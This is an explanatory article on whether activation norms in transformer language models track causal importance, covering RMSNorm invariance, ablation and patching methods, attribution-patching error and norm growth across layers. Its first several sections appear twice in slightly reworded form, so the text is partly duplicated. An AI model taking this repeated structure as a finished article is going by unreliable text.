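# Activation norm and causal importance in transformer language models

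## What activation norm and causal importance measure

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At every layer the model holds one vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the activation norm is the length of that vector. Anyone who can run the model can calculate the norm with very little computation and without labelled data or further training, which probably explains why researchers keep trying to use it to study the model's internal processing. One interpretation is that a token with a high norm matters to the model's answer, or that the model does a lot of work on it. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a strong version of this view, calling the norm a signal of "reasoning intensity" and linking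 high norms to critical steps of reasoning.

Causal importance is separate from activation norm. To measure it, a researcher alters an activation (any intermediate value the model computes), reruns the rest of the computation, and records how much the output changes. Whether the two quantities are correlated in a given model has to be tested by experiment. But a fair amount about their relationship follows from the architecture alone, and some of it counts against the idea that a long vector must be important.

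### The residual stream and its length

The usual vocabulary comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which works on one token at a time. Neither block replaces the vector. A block "reads" by taking a linear projection of it, and "writes" by adding its own output back in. If h(l) is the vector just before block l, then

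h(l+1) = h(l) + write

and the running vector h is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus every write so far. An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues show that the block's output is exactly the sum of one vector per head, so it makes sense to speak of the write of a single head, and of the norm of that write.

The norm in question is the Euclidean or L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares:

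|h| = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²)

When a block adds a write w, the new length depends on the angle between w and what was there before:

|h + w|² = |h|² + |w|² + 2 h·w

where h·w is the dot product. Take an h of length 4 and a write of length 3. The result has length 7 if they point the same way, 5 if they stand at right angles, and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The norm of the residual stream is therefore a poor tally of how much the blocks have written. Elhage and colleagues even saw hints that some heads and feed-forward neurons clear out old information by writing its negative. A write of that kind does a real job and leaves the vector shorter.

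Still, the norm is at least a property of the vector itself, not of the coordinates used to represent it. In the simplified models that Elhage and colleagues analyse, rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The rotation would change the values of individual coordinates but not the norm.

### What RMSNorm removes

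Blocks do not take the residual vector as it stands. In many models a step called RMSNorm comes first. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper stand-in for LayerNorm, an older step that also subtracts the mean; they found comparable performance with running times 7% to 64% lower. For each coordinate i,

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = γᵢ hᵢ / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + hₙ²)/n) = |h|/√n

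The γᵢ are learned gains, one per coordinate, which stay fixed after training. Dividing by the RMS puts every vector on a sphere of radius √n, so the input's norm does not affect the output. The gains then stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) points out that the gains alone determine its shape.

The proof takes one line. For any positive number c, RMS(c·h) = c·RMS(h), so

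RMSNorm(c·h)ᵢ = γᵢ c hᵢ / (c RMS(h)) = γᵢ hᵢ / RMS(h) = RMSNorm(h)ᵢ

(Working code adds a small constant under the square root to prevent division by zero, but the constant matters only for vectors very close to zero.) LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, has the same property.

After the last block, the model normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, the raw scores for every possible next token. Multiplying the final state by ten before this normalisation leaves the logits unchanged. The length of the final state therefore has no causal effect on the prediction, however large it is and however well it correlates with anything else.

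At earlier layers, increasing the length of the residual state h(l) can change the output by making everything the later blocks add count for less. Suppose someone doubles h(l) halfway up the model. The next block receives the same normalised input and so produces the same write, but that write is now a smaller share of the sum, 2h(l) + write. For example, a write of length 10 at right angles to a state of length 100 turns that state by 5.7 degrees, but the same write turns a state of length 200 by only 2.9 degrees. Since residual norms tend to grow with depth, later writes often need to be longer to turn the state as far.

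Doubling the embeddings and every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream doubles every residual norm in the model, but leaves the normalised input to each block and the model's outputs unchanged. A raw norm of 300 in one model and 30 in another is therefore not evidence that the first model's activations have more effect on its output.

### Measuring a causal effect

The causal effect of an activation is the change in the model's output when a researcher alters that activation and reruns the rest of the computation. This definition doesn't specify the replacement value. Ablation uses a value meant to represent the component's absence. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation uses the activation from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly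 more principled than zero because zero isn't a special value for the model.

In activation patching, the researcher chooses the other input more deliberately. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The researcher first runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second run uses a matched prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the second with one activation overwritten by its stored value from the first. If this raises "Paris" relative to "Rome", the overwritten activation carried something that affects the answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend scoring the effect by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", rescaled so that 0 is the unpatched second run and 1 is full recovery of the first.

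Which activations count as important then depends on the pair of prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching from "The Louvre is in" into the Colosseum prompt finds where the model handles the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds where it stores the language of the prompt. The Colosseum prompt has the same norms in both cases, one per token and layer. Since an activation can be decisive for the first contrast and irrelevant to the second, no single number can measure its importance to both.

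The result also depends on the direction of the copy. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the clean ones are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two toy circuits in which a component C depends on A and B. If C requires both inputs, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone disrupts C. If C requires only one input, restoring A alone is enough, but corrupting A alone has no effect because B still carries the signal.

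The second circuit has a counterpart in real models. Some attention heads take over a task only after a researcher ablates the head that normally performs it. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, these backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. The toy circuits and the backup heads both show that a component can carry the relevant information and still have little or no measured effect. *PatchLens* (2026), an adaptation of these methods for non-experts, explains that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, which is true only as a first approximation. Unless the experiment ran in both directions, a small measured effect for a high-norm token is weaker evidence against its importance than it looks.

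### The replacement value changes the answer

Li and Janson (2024) compare ablation methods in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* and distinguish two ways in which replacing an activation can hurt a model. The replacement deletes information that the original activation carried about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure when they ask about importance. It can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of activations that never arose in training. To limit spoofing, they propose optimal ablation, which uses gradient descent to find the constant replacement that does the least damage on average.

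One study tested ablation methods on GPT-2 small with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For every attention head and feed-forward block, it measured how much ablating that component changed the model's predictions. The reference method was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

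| Replacement value | Effect under optimal ablation as a share of the effect under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, zero ablation gave about nine times the effect of optimal ablation, resampling between five and six times, and the mean three times. That the other methods come out higher is no discovery, since Li and Janson prove that the optimal constant gives the lowest loss of any replacement that ignores the input. The size of the gap is the finding. They put all of the excess down to spoofing, which would make most of what zero ablation reports on this task an artefact of the zeros. The last column matters more for anyone who wants to correlate importance with norms, because it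 concerns the order of the components. Zero ablation ranks them rather differently from the reference, so a norm could correlate well with importance under one method and badly under another. (Counterfactual ablation is itself a choice, and it needs prompts that someone can match word for word.)

The ranking of the ablation methods also varies between studies. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B and measured how often the model's top guess for the next token was right. The intact model scored 60.05%. Replacing each neuron's activation with its mean lowered accuracy to 49.71%, with zero to 48.03%, and with its most common value to 51.30%. Resampling lowered it to between 17.93% and 27.01%. Resampling therefore did far more damage than zeros, whereas Li and Janson found that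 it did less. Two differences in design may explain much of this, though nobody has tested them. Pochinkov et al. ablated thousands of neurons at once, and they drew their resampled values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text instead of from other sentences of the same task.

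## What activation norm and causal importance measure

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At every layer, the model holds one vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The activation norm is the length of that vector. Anyone who can run the model can calculate the norm with almost no extra computation and without labelled data or further training, which probably explains some of its appeal as a measure of what happens inside the model. One interpretation is that a token with a long vector matters to the model's answer, or that the model does a lot of work on it. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes a strong version of this claim, calling the norm a signal of "reasoning intensity" and linking high norms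 to critical steps of reasoning.

Causal importance is a separate quantity from activation norm. To measure it, a researcher alters an activation (any intermediate value the model computes), reruns the rest of the computation, and records how much the output changes. Experiments can test whether the two quantities are correlated in a given model, but the architecture alone gives some reasons to doubt that a vector with a large norm must be important.

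### The residual stream and its length

The usual vocabulary comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which works on one token at a time. Neither block replaces the vector. A block "reads" by taking a linear projection of it, and "writes" by adding its own output back in. If h(l) is the vector just before block l, then

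h(l+1) = h(l) + write

and the running vector h is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus every write so far. An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues show that the block's output is exactly the sum of one vector per head, so it makes sense to speak of the write of a single head, and of the norm of that write.

The norm in question is the Euclidean or L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares:

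|h| = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²)

When a block adds a write w, the new length depends on the angle between w and what was there before:

|h + w|² = |h|² + |w|² + 2 h·w

where h·w is the dot product. Take an h of length 4 and a write of length 3. The result has length 7 if they point the same way, 5 if they stand at right angles, and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The norm of the residual stream is therefore a poor tally of how much the blocks have written. Elhage and colleagues even saw hints that some heads and feed-forward neurons clear out old information by writing its negative. A write of that kind does a real job and can leave the vector shorter.

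The norm still has the advantage that it does not depend on the coordinates in which the model happens to store the vector. In the simplified models that Elhage and colleagues analyse, rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The rotation would change the value in any single coordinate but not the norm.

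### What RMSNorm removes

Blocks do not take the residual vector as it stands. In many models a step called RMSNorm comes first. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper stand-in for LayerNorm, an older step that also subtracts the mean; they found comparable performance with running times 7% to 64% lower. For each coordinate i,

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = γᵢ hᵢ / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + hₙ²)/n) = |h|/√n

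The γᵢ are learned gains, one per coordinate, which stay fixed after training. Dividing by the RMS puts every vector on a sphere of radius √n, which the gains then stretch into an ellipsoid. As *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) points out, the gains alone define this ellipsoid. The output does not depend on the input vector's norm.

The proof takes one line. For any positive number c, RMS(c·h) = c·RMS(h), so

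RMSNorm(c·h)ᵢ = γᵢ c hᵢ / (c RMS(h)) = γᵢ hᵢ / RMS(h) = RMSNorm(h)ᵢ

(Working code adds a small constant under the square root to prevent division by zero. It matters only for vectors very close to zero.) LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, has the same property.

After the last block, the model normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, the raw scores for every possible next token. Multiplying the final state by ten before this normalisation leaves the logits unchanged. The length of the final state therefore has no causal effect on the prediction, even if it is large or correlates well with other quantities.

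Earlier layers are less simple. Suppose someone doubles h(l) halfway up the model. The next block receives the same normalised input as before and so produces the same write, but the sum is now 2h(l) + write, and the write makes up a smaller share of it. With numbers: a write of length 10 at right angles to a state of length 100 turns that state by 5.7 degrees, and the same write turns a state of length 200 by only 2.9 degrees. Length in the middle of the model works a bit like inertia. It can change the output, but only through this ratio. If someone also doubled all the later writes to that token, the output would go back to exactly what it was. (Residual norms tend to grow with depth, so a late write often has to be longer to turn the vector as far.)

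Doubling the embeddings and every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream doubles every residual norm in a model but leaves its outputs unchanged, because each block still receives the same normalised input. A raw norm of 300 in one model and 30 in another is therefore no reason to think that the first model does more of anything.

### Measuring a causal effect

The causal effect of an activation is the change in the model's output when a researcher alters that activation and reruns the rest of the computation. This definition doesn't specify the new value. Ablation uses a value meant to represent the component's absence: zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation uses the activation from another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled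 than zero because zero is not a special value for an activation.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a deliberately matched prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. In the first, the model runs on a clean prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. In the second, it runs on a matched prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the second but replaces one activation with its stored value from the first. If the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the activation carries information that matters to the answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring this effect with the logit difference, which is the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", scaled so that 0 matches the unpatched second run and 1 matches the first.

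The importance that patching measures depends on the pair of prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching from "The Louvre is in" into the Colosseum prompt shows where the model handles the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where it stores the language of the prompt. The Colosseum prompt and its activation norms are the same in both cases. An activation can be decisive for the first contrast and irrelevant to the second, so no single number can measure its importance for both.

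The direction of the copy also affects what the test measures. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether an activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two toy circuits in which a component C depends on A and B. If C requires both inputs, restoring A alone changes nothing because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone disrupts C. If either input is enough, restoring A alone restores C, but corrupting A alone has no effect because B still carries the signal.

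This kind of redundancy occurs in real models. Some attention heads don't contribute to a task until a researcher ablates the head that normally performs it, and then they take over. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, this compensation replaced about 0.7 of the lost contribution. Patching a component that carries the relevant information can therefore have little or no effect. *PatchLens* (2026), an adaptation of these methods for non-experts, says that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the information was encoded elsewhere, but this is only a first approximation. A null result on a high-norm token is weaker evidence against the token's importance than it looks, at least if the experiment ran in only one direction.

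### The replacement value changes the answer

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the ablation methods and distinguishes two ways that replacing an activation can hurt a model's performance. The replacement deletes information that the original activation carried about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure when they ask about importance. It can also insert false information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of activations that never arose in training. Li and Janson call this spoofing. To limit spoofing, they propose optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average. They find this constant by gradient descent.

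They tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". They measured how much ablating attention heads and feed-forward blocks changed the model's predictions. For comparison, they used counterfactual ablation, which replaces activations with those from a copy of the sentence with different names.

| Replacement value | Effect under optimal ablation as a share of the effect under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
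|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation gave about nine times the effect of optimal ablation, resampling gave between five and six times, and mean ablation gave three times. Li and Janson prove that the optimal constant gives the lowest loss of any replacement that ignores the input, so only the size of the gap is a finding. They attribute all of the excess to spoofing. If they are right, most of the effect that zero ablation measures on this task is a side effect of the zeros.

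The last column matters more for correlating importance with norms because it concerns how the components are ranked. Zero ablation ranks them rather differently from counterfactual ablation, so a norm could correlate well with importance under one method and badly under another. Counterfactual ablation is also only one possible method, and it requires prompts that can be matched almost word for word.

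The ranking of ablation methods by damage also changes between experiments. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B and measured how often the model's top prediction for the next token was right. Accuracy fell from 60.05% in the intact model to 51.30% when each ablated neuron was set to its most common value, 49.71% when set to its mean, 48.03% when set to zero, and between 17.93% and 27.01% with resampling. Resampling therefore did far more damage than zeroing, whereas Li and Janson found that it did less. Much of this difference may arise because Pochinkov and colleagues ablated half the neurons at once and drew their resampled values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text instead of from other sentences of the same task.

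Patching has the same weakness. To find the layers involved in factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt either by adding random noise to the subject's embedding or by swapping in a similar subject. The noise produced a peak two to five times as high as the swap did, and a peak around layer 16 that was clear with noise was not salient at all with the swap.

### The first-order estimate

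Exact patching needs a separate run for every activation. A standard shortcut, attribution patching, estimates all the effects from one gradient calculation, and its formula is the clearest way to see what length has to do with importance. Let M be the output score, say a logit difference, as a function of an activation a. Let g be the gradient of M at a, the vector of rates at which M changes as each coordinate of a changes, and let δ be the change that the researcher makes. To first order,

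M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ g·δ = |g| |δ| cos θ

where θ is the angle between g and δ. A change has a large effect if the output is sensitive at that point, if the change is long, and if it lines up with the direction in which the output is sensitive. Length is one factor, and a small cosine can cancel it.

Suppose |g| = 0.1. A change of length 50 with a cosine of 0.01 has an estimated effect of 0.1 × 50 × 0.01 = 0.05. A change of length 5 with a cosine of 0.8 has an estimated effect of 0.1 × 5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The second change is a tenth as long and has eight times the effect. A long change with no particular relation to the task would have a cosine near 0.01, because two random directions in n dimensions have a typical cosine of around 1/√n, which is 0.016 for a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions.

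The norm of the activation, |a|, enters the formula only through the choice of δ. Zero ablation changes the activation by −a, so |δ| = |a| and longer activations get larger changes by construction. Some correlation between norm and effect is therefore likely even if norm is otherwise uninformative about importance. Under mean ablation, |δ| is the activation's distance from the average. A head that adds the same long vector on every input would look important under zero ablation but have no effect under mean ablation. This difference matters a good deal for the very large activations on first tokens.

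At the final state, M(c·h) = M(h). Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives g·h = 0, so the gradient is perpendicular to the state. Differentiating with respect to h gives g(c·h) = g(h)/c, so the gradient shrinks as the state gets longer. A nudge of a given length therefore changes M less when the final state is long than when it is short. Zhang and Sennrich's gradient formula has both properties, since it divides by the RMS and subtracts the part that lies along the vector.

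The estimate can fail badly in the same case. Zeroing the final state means δ = −h, and since g·h = 0, the estimate predicts no effect. But in a model with RMSNorm and no output bias, zeroing the final state sets every logit to zero, which makes every token in the vocabulary equally likely. The estimate fails because it is a linear approximation that holds for small changes, and this change is as large as the state itself.

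Less extreme failures are common. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as ½ δᵀHδ plus a remainder, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. They compared the estimate with exact patching on fourteen model-task pairs, using the five components with the largest true effects. The average error ranged from about 7% of the range of true effects (Gemma-2-2B on a number-comparison task) to about 69% (Pythia-410M on factual recall). The estimate understated the importance of one GPT-2 attention head by a factor of 4.4, placing it 27th when its true effect ranked seventh. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the nonlinear response of the rest of the network to a change. Removing LayerNorm, a plausible source of the error, hardly improved the estimates for the residual stream when *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared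 GPT-2 Small with a version fine-tuned to work without it.

Other measurements vary widely. For connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a weak match between estimated and true effects (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice the true size. For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, *RelP* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.006, which rose to 0.956 after a change to the rules for passing gradients backwards. The errors can also be concentrated in a few components. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error. One known cause of error is saturated attention. An attention weight α that starts near zero becomes large only after its underlying score has risen by about log(1/α), or about 7 for a weight of 0.001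 (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026). A gradient taken at the starting point misses nearly all of this change.

So g·δ is unreliable as a measurement, and a study that relies on it should check its main results with exact patching. The argument that the length of δ alone doesn't determine its effect still holds. The second-order term grows with the square of |δ|, but it also depends on direction, because the curvature in H varies with direction.

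### Tools that work with directions

Work on norms often uses three other methods, which all deal with direction. One is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to approximate an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. An encoder computes the weights, most of which are zero, and a decoder adds up the weighted directions. People then name each feature after the texts on which its weight is high, but the name is an interpretation and needs to be tested separately.

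A directional probe is a single learned direction v for one property, such as whether a statement is true. Its reading on an activation h is the dot product v·h, which equals |v||h|cos θ, where θ is the angle between v and h. Unless h is normalised first, a longer activation gives a stronger reading at the same angle.

In steering, a researcher adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs and observes how the output changes. Because this is an intervention, it can give causal evidence about a direction, whereas a probe gives only correlational evidence. How much a given vector changes the direction of the residual stream activation depends on that activation's norm.

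### Three claims about large norms

"The norm matters" can mean at least three things, which are easily confused. Zhang, Ding and colleagues use "reasoning intensity" to refer to how much work the model does, and "critical steps" to refer to importance. These can differ, because a model could do a lot of work that never affects its answer.

The most modest claim is that a large norm marks where important processing happens, even if the length itself has no effect and could be a by-product. To support this claim, a study needs to measure causal effects for tokens or components across the whole range of norms and find that those with high norms reliably have larger effects. It also needs either a replacement value that doesn't change longer vectors more than shorter ones, or a control for the size of the change. Finally, the norm has to predict importance better than simpler markers do. If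 high norms occur mainly at certain positions or on certain kinds of token, position or token type may predict importance just as well, and the norm would add no information.

A stronger claim is that the size itself has a causal effect. The test is to multiply the activation by a positive constant c, which keeps its direction, and rerun the model. A control applies a change of the same length that alters the direction instead. Removing a high-norm vector or swapping it for another does not test this claim, because the original direction is lost along with the length. The algebra already rules out an effect of size for the final state. Size could have an effect at earlier layers, but this would not necessarily mean that the vector is involved in important processing. A very long vector could matter because it makes what later blocks write to that token small by comparison.

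The claim that the norm measures computational load is the hardest to test, because nobody has a direct measure of load. Studies use stand-ins such as problem difficulty, the presence of written-out reasoning, or uncertainty about the next token. Good evidence would hold the token, its position and the layer fixed, vary only how much the model has to work out, and find that the norm rises with it. Without those controls, a difference in norm between reasoning text and direct answers could come from their different words. Agreement among several stand-ins would also strengthen the evidence, because any one of them could correlate with the norm for reasons unrelated to load. For example, uncertainty about the next token can be high because a problem is hard or because many different words would fit equally well.

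## Norm growth from layer to layer

In most transformers, the residual norm rises with depth, largely regardless of the token. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, documented the pattern in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They ran dozens of prompts through the model and recorded the norm at every layer and position. Their averages exclude position 0, which holds a fixed start marker and whose norm follows a different curve. At the other positions, the norm grew by a nearly constant factor of about 1.045 per layer between layers 5 and 41. At that rate, it doubles roughly every 16 layers and would grow by a factor of about 8.3 over all 48.

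Most of the other models they compared also had long stretches of exponential growth. The smallest ones, distilgpt2 and GPT-2 small, grew faster than exponentially, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI the norm fell near the end. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) also reports an exponential trend across its models, but its one worked example calls for caution because it gives a norm of 941.86 at layer 31 of LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has only 16 layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) calls norm growth a well-known phenomenon in pre-norm transformers, which normalise each block's input but not its output.

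Geometry alone would produce some growth. If the embedding and every write had length 1 and were all at right angles, the state would have length √(1 + l) after l writes, which is 7 after 48. That isn't far from 8.3, so the total growth is less informative than how it is spread across layers. With these equal writes, the growth factor per layer falls as the state gets longer, to about 1.012 by layer 40. To keep it at 1.045, the later writes have to be longer. A write along the state has to be 4.5% of the state's length, while one at right angles has to be about 30%. Heimersheim and Turner found that the measured writes were too short to produce the growth at right angles, so the writes must point partly along the existing state.

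### Why later writes get longer

Heimersheim and Turner think that later blocks write vectors with larger norms because earlier content is hard to erase. Suppose an early block has written a vector v that is no longer useful. A later block could remove it by writing −v, but that block reads a normalised state, in which v is divided by the norm of the whole state. Unless the block can predict that norm, it can't match the norm of v. It is easier to write new content with a larger norm, so that the old content stays in the residual stream but makes up an ever smaller share of it.

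Their experiments mainly tested how the growth arises. In the attention blocks, the matrices that carry content from one token to another grew with depth at about the same rate as the blocks' output. When they fed random vectors of a fixed size into the feed-forward blocks, the output between layers 30 and 43 again grew at about the same rate as it did with real inputs. Later layers therefore write longer vectors even when the input is noise, which makes it hard to explain the growth as a response to difficult text. However, random vectors gave much larger outputs than real ones, partly because they activated about four times as many neurons, and none of the separate feed-forward weight matrices grew at the expected rate. The share of active neurons did rise between about layers 5 and 20.

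The pair said in the comments that they had only a guess about why training produces this growth. At first they saw indirect support for it in weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, since growth that persists despite the penalty presumably has some benefit. They later added that training often exempts the normalisation gains from weight decay, so a model may be able to increase the norm of its writes with little penalty.

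Readers of the post offered other explanations. Zach Furman suggested that exponential growth is natural in any system that applies many steps in a row, for the same reason that training gradients can vanish or explode in deep networks. The reply was that pre-norm models largely avoid that problem, because every write has a direct path to the output. Another commenter argued that gradient descent mainly changes the last layers, but conceded that the curve from a toy simulation wasn't exponential after all. Someone else thought that later layers have more influence because their inputs are better processed. Another suggestion was that longer vectors let a layer select among more nearly perpendicular directions, but it is hard to see how this would work, because normalisation removes the extra length before the layer reads the vector. The falling norms in the Pythia models (one of EleutherAI's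 families) may have a more mundane cause, since the drop comes in the last two layers and these models use a different tokenizer from GPT-2.

One comment contained an idea that could be tested by training a model that multiplies the old state by about 0.957 (1/1.045) before adding each write. Old content would then fade without any growth in the norm. If norm growth helps because it makes old content fade, this model's writes should not need to get longer.

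### Relative write size

Because norms grow from layer to layer, raw norms from different layers can't be compared directly. A norm of 200 may be average at layer 40, while a norm of 100 may be unusually large at layer 10. A study that pooled tokens from all layers and correlated norm with importance would mostly measure the effect of depth.

The same goes for writes. For a write w added to a state h, the relative write size is

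r = |w| / |h|

and if φ is the angle between w and h, the state turns by an angle θ, where

tan θ = r sin φ / (1 + r cos φ)

A write at right angles to the state turns it by an angle θ, where tan θ = r and r is the write's length divided by the state's. A write of length 10 therefore turns a state of length 200 by 2.9 degrees and a state of length 20 by 26.6 degrees. When r is below 1, the largest possible turn in any direction is arcsin r, so a small r guarantees a small turn. A large r doesn't guarantee a large turn, because a write that points along the state doesn't turn it at all, whatever its size.

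In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured r and the cosine of φ in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The norm of the state grew quickly with depth, and the writes grew more slowly. Relative write size was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, most of all for attention, and recovered only in the last few layers. The cosine was negative through much of the first half, so the writes partly opposed the existing state. It changed sign at about the same place as the drop and was positive in the second half.

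Late writes in this model are therefore small relative to the state they are added to, and they point partly in its direction, so they lengthen it without rotating it much. Outside the last few layers, the norm is highest where the blocks change the state's direction least. The negative cosines also complicate the claim that pre-norm models can't easily erase features. Csordás and colleagues interpret these cosines as erasure, but caution that a write can erase one feature and add another at the same time, and the cosine would not show the addition.

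### Skipping the late layers

A small turn can still matter, so the question needs an intervention. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time by passing its input straight on to the next layer, and measured how much the later writes changed. They took the largest change over all prompts and positions, so that a layer needed only occasionally would still register. The results depend on which effect one asks about:

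- Skipping a layer in the second half changed the later layers' writes much less than skipping one in the first half.
- When they skipped layers only at earlier tokens and looked at the tokens that followed, the second half had almost no effect, apart from some layers at the very top.
- For the prediction at the current token, late layers were about as important as early ones.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the current prediction and computes little that later layers or tokens reuse. The high-norm layers matter less than the lower-norm layers by the first two measures and about equally by the third, so importance does not increase with norm.

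Layer-removal experiments also indicate that a model's sensitivity to losing a layer does not rise steadily with the norm. Csordás and colleagues cite Gromov and others, who removed half of a model's layers with little loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but a larger loss on maths. They also cite Lad and others, who found that models tolerate skipping most layers, but not the first and last ones. The first layers have the lowest norms in the model, and the last ones often have the highest.

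Norm growth may partly explain why late layers have weak effects. When the residual stream has a very large norm, adding a layer's much smaller output barely changes its direction, however useful that output would have been to later blocks.

### Effective depth

Csordás and colleagues found no evidence that harder problems draw more on the later, high-norm layers. One might expect such a pattern if a high norm were a sign of heavy processing. Their score, which rises when later layers have more influence, did not increase with difficulty on a maths benchmark or with the number of reasoning steps in a set of multi-step factual questions. They used 20 examples for each difficulty level and 20 for each number of steps.

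Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the search to the Qwen2.5 models. One of their definitions of effective depth is the layer at which the average cosine between write and state turns from negative to positive. They divided this layer's number by the total number of layers and compared the result between base models and versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning. Their three tasks were HellaSwag (everyday language understanding), GSM8K and AIME24 (a high-school maths contest).

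| Model size | HellaSwag, base / reasoning | GSM8K, base / reasoning | AIME24, base / reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.61 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.64 |
| 7B | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| 14B | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| 32B | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.73 |

The transition isn't reliably deeper for contest maths than for everyday language, and reasoning training doesn't reliably deepen it either. But the measure is crude. Hu and colleagues also define the transition as the point where the model's intermediate guesses at the next token begin to overlap with its final ones. By that definition, the transition for the 32B base model on HellaSwag comes at 0.97 of the depth instead of 0.69. They acknowledge that some of their measures are unstable.

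Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use the same term for something different. They ask how many distinguishable states the stream passes through. For a model with L layers,

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

where the sum runs over k from 1 to L − 1, and ρ(k) is the average similarity between states k layers apart, on a scale from 0 to 1. If all states were unrelated, D would equal L, and if all were alike, D would be 1. In the models with 7 billion parameters or more, which have 32 to 64 layers, D came out between 1.15 and 2.30.

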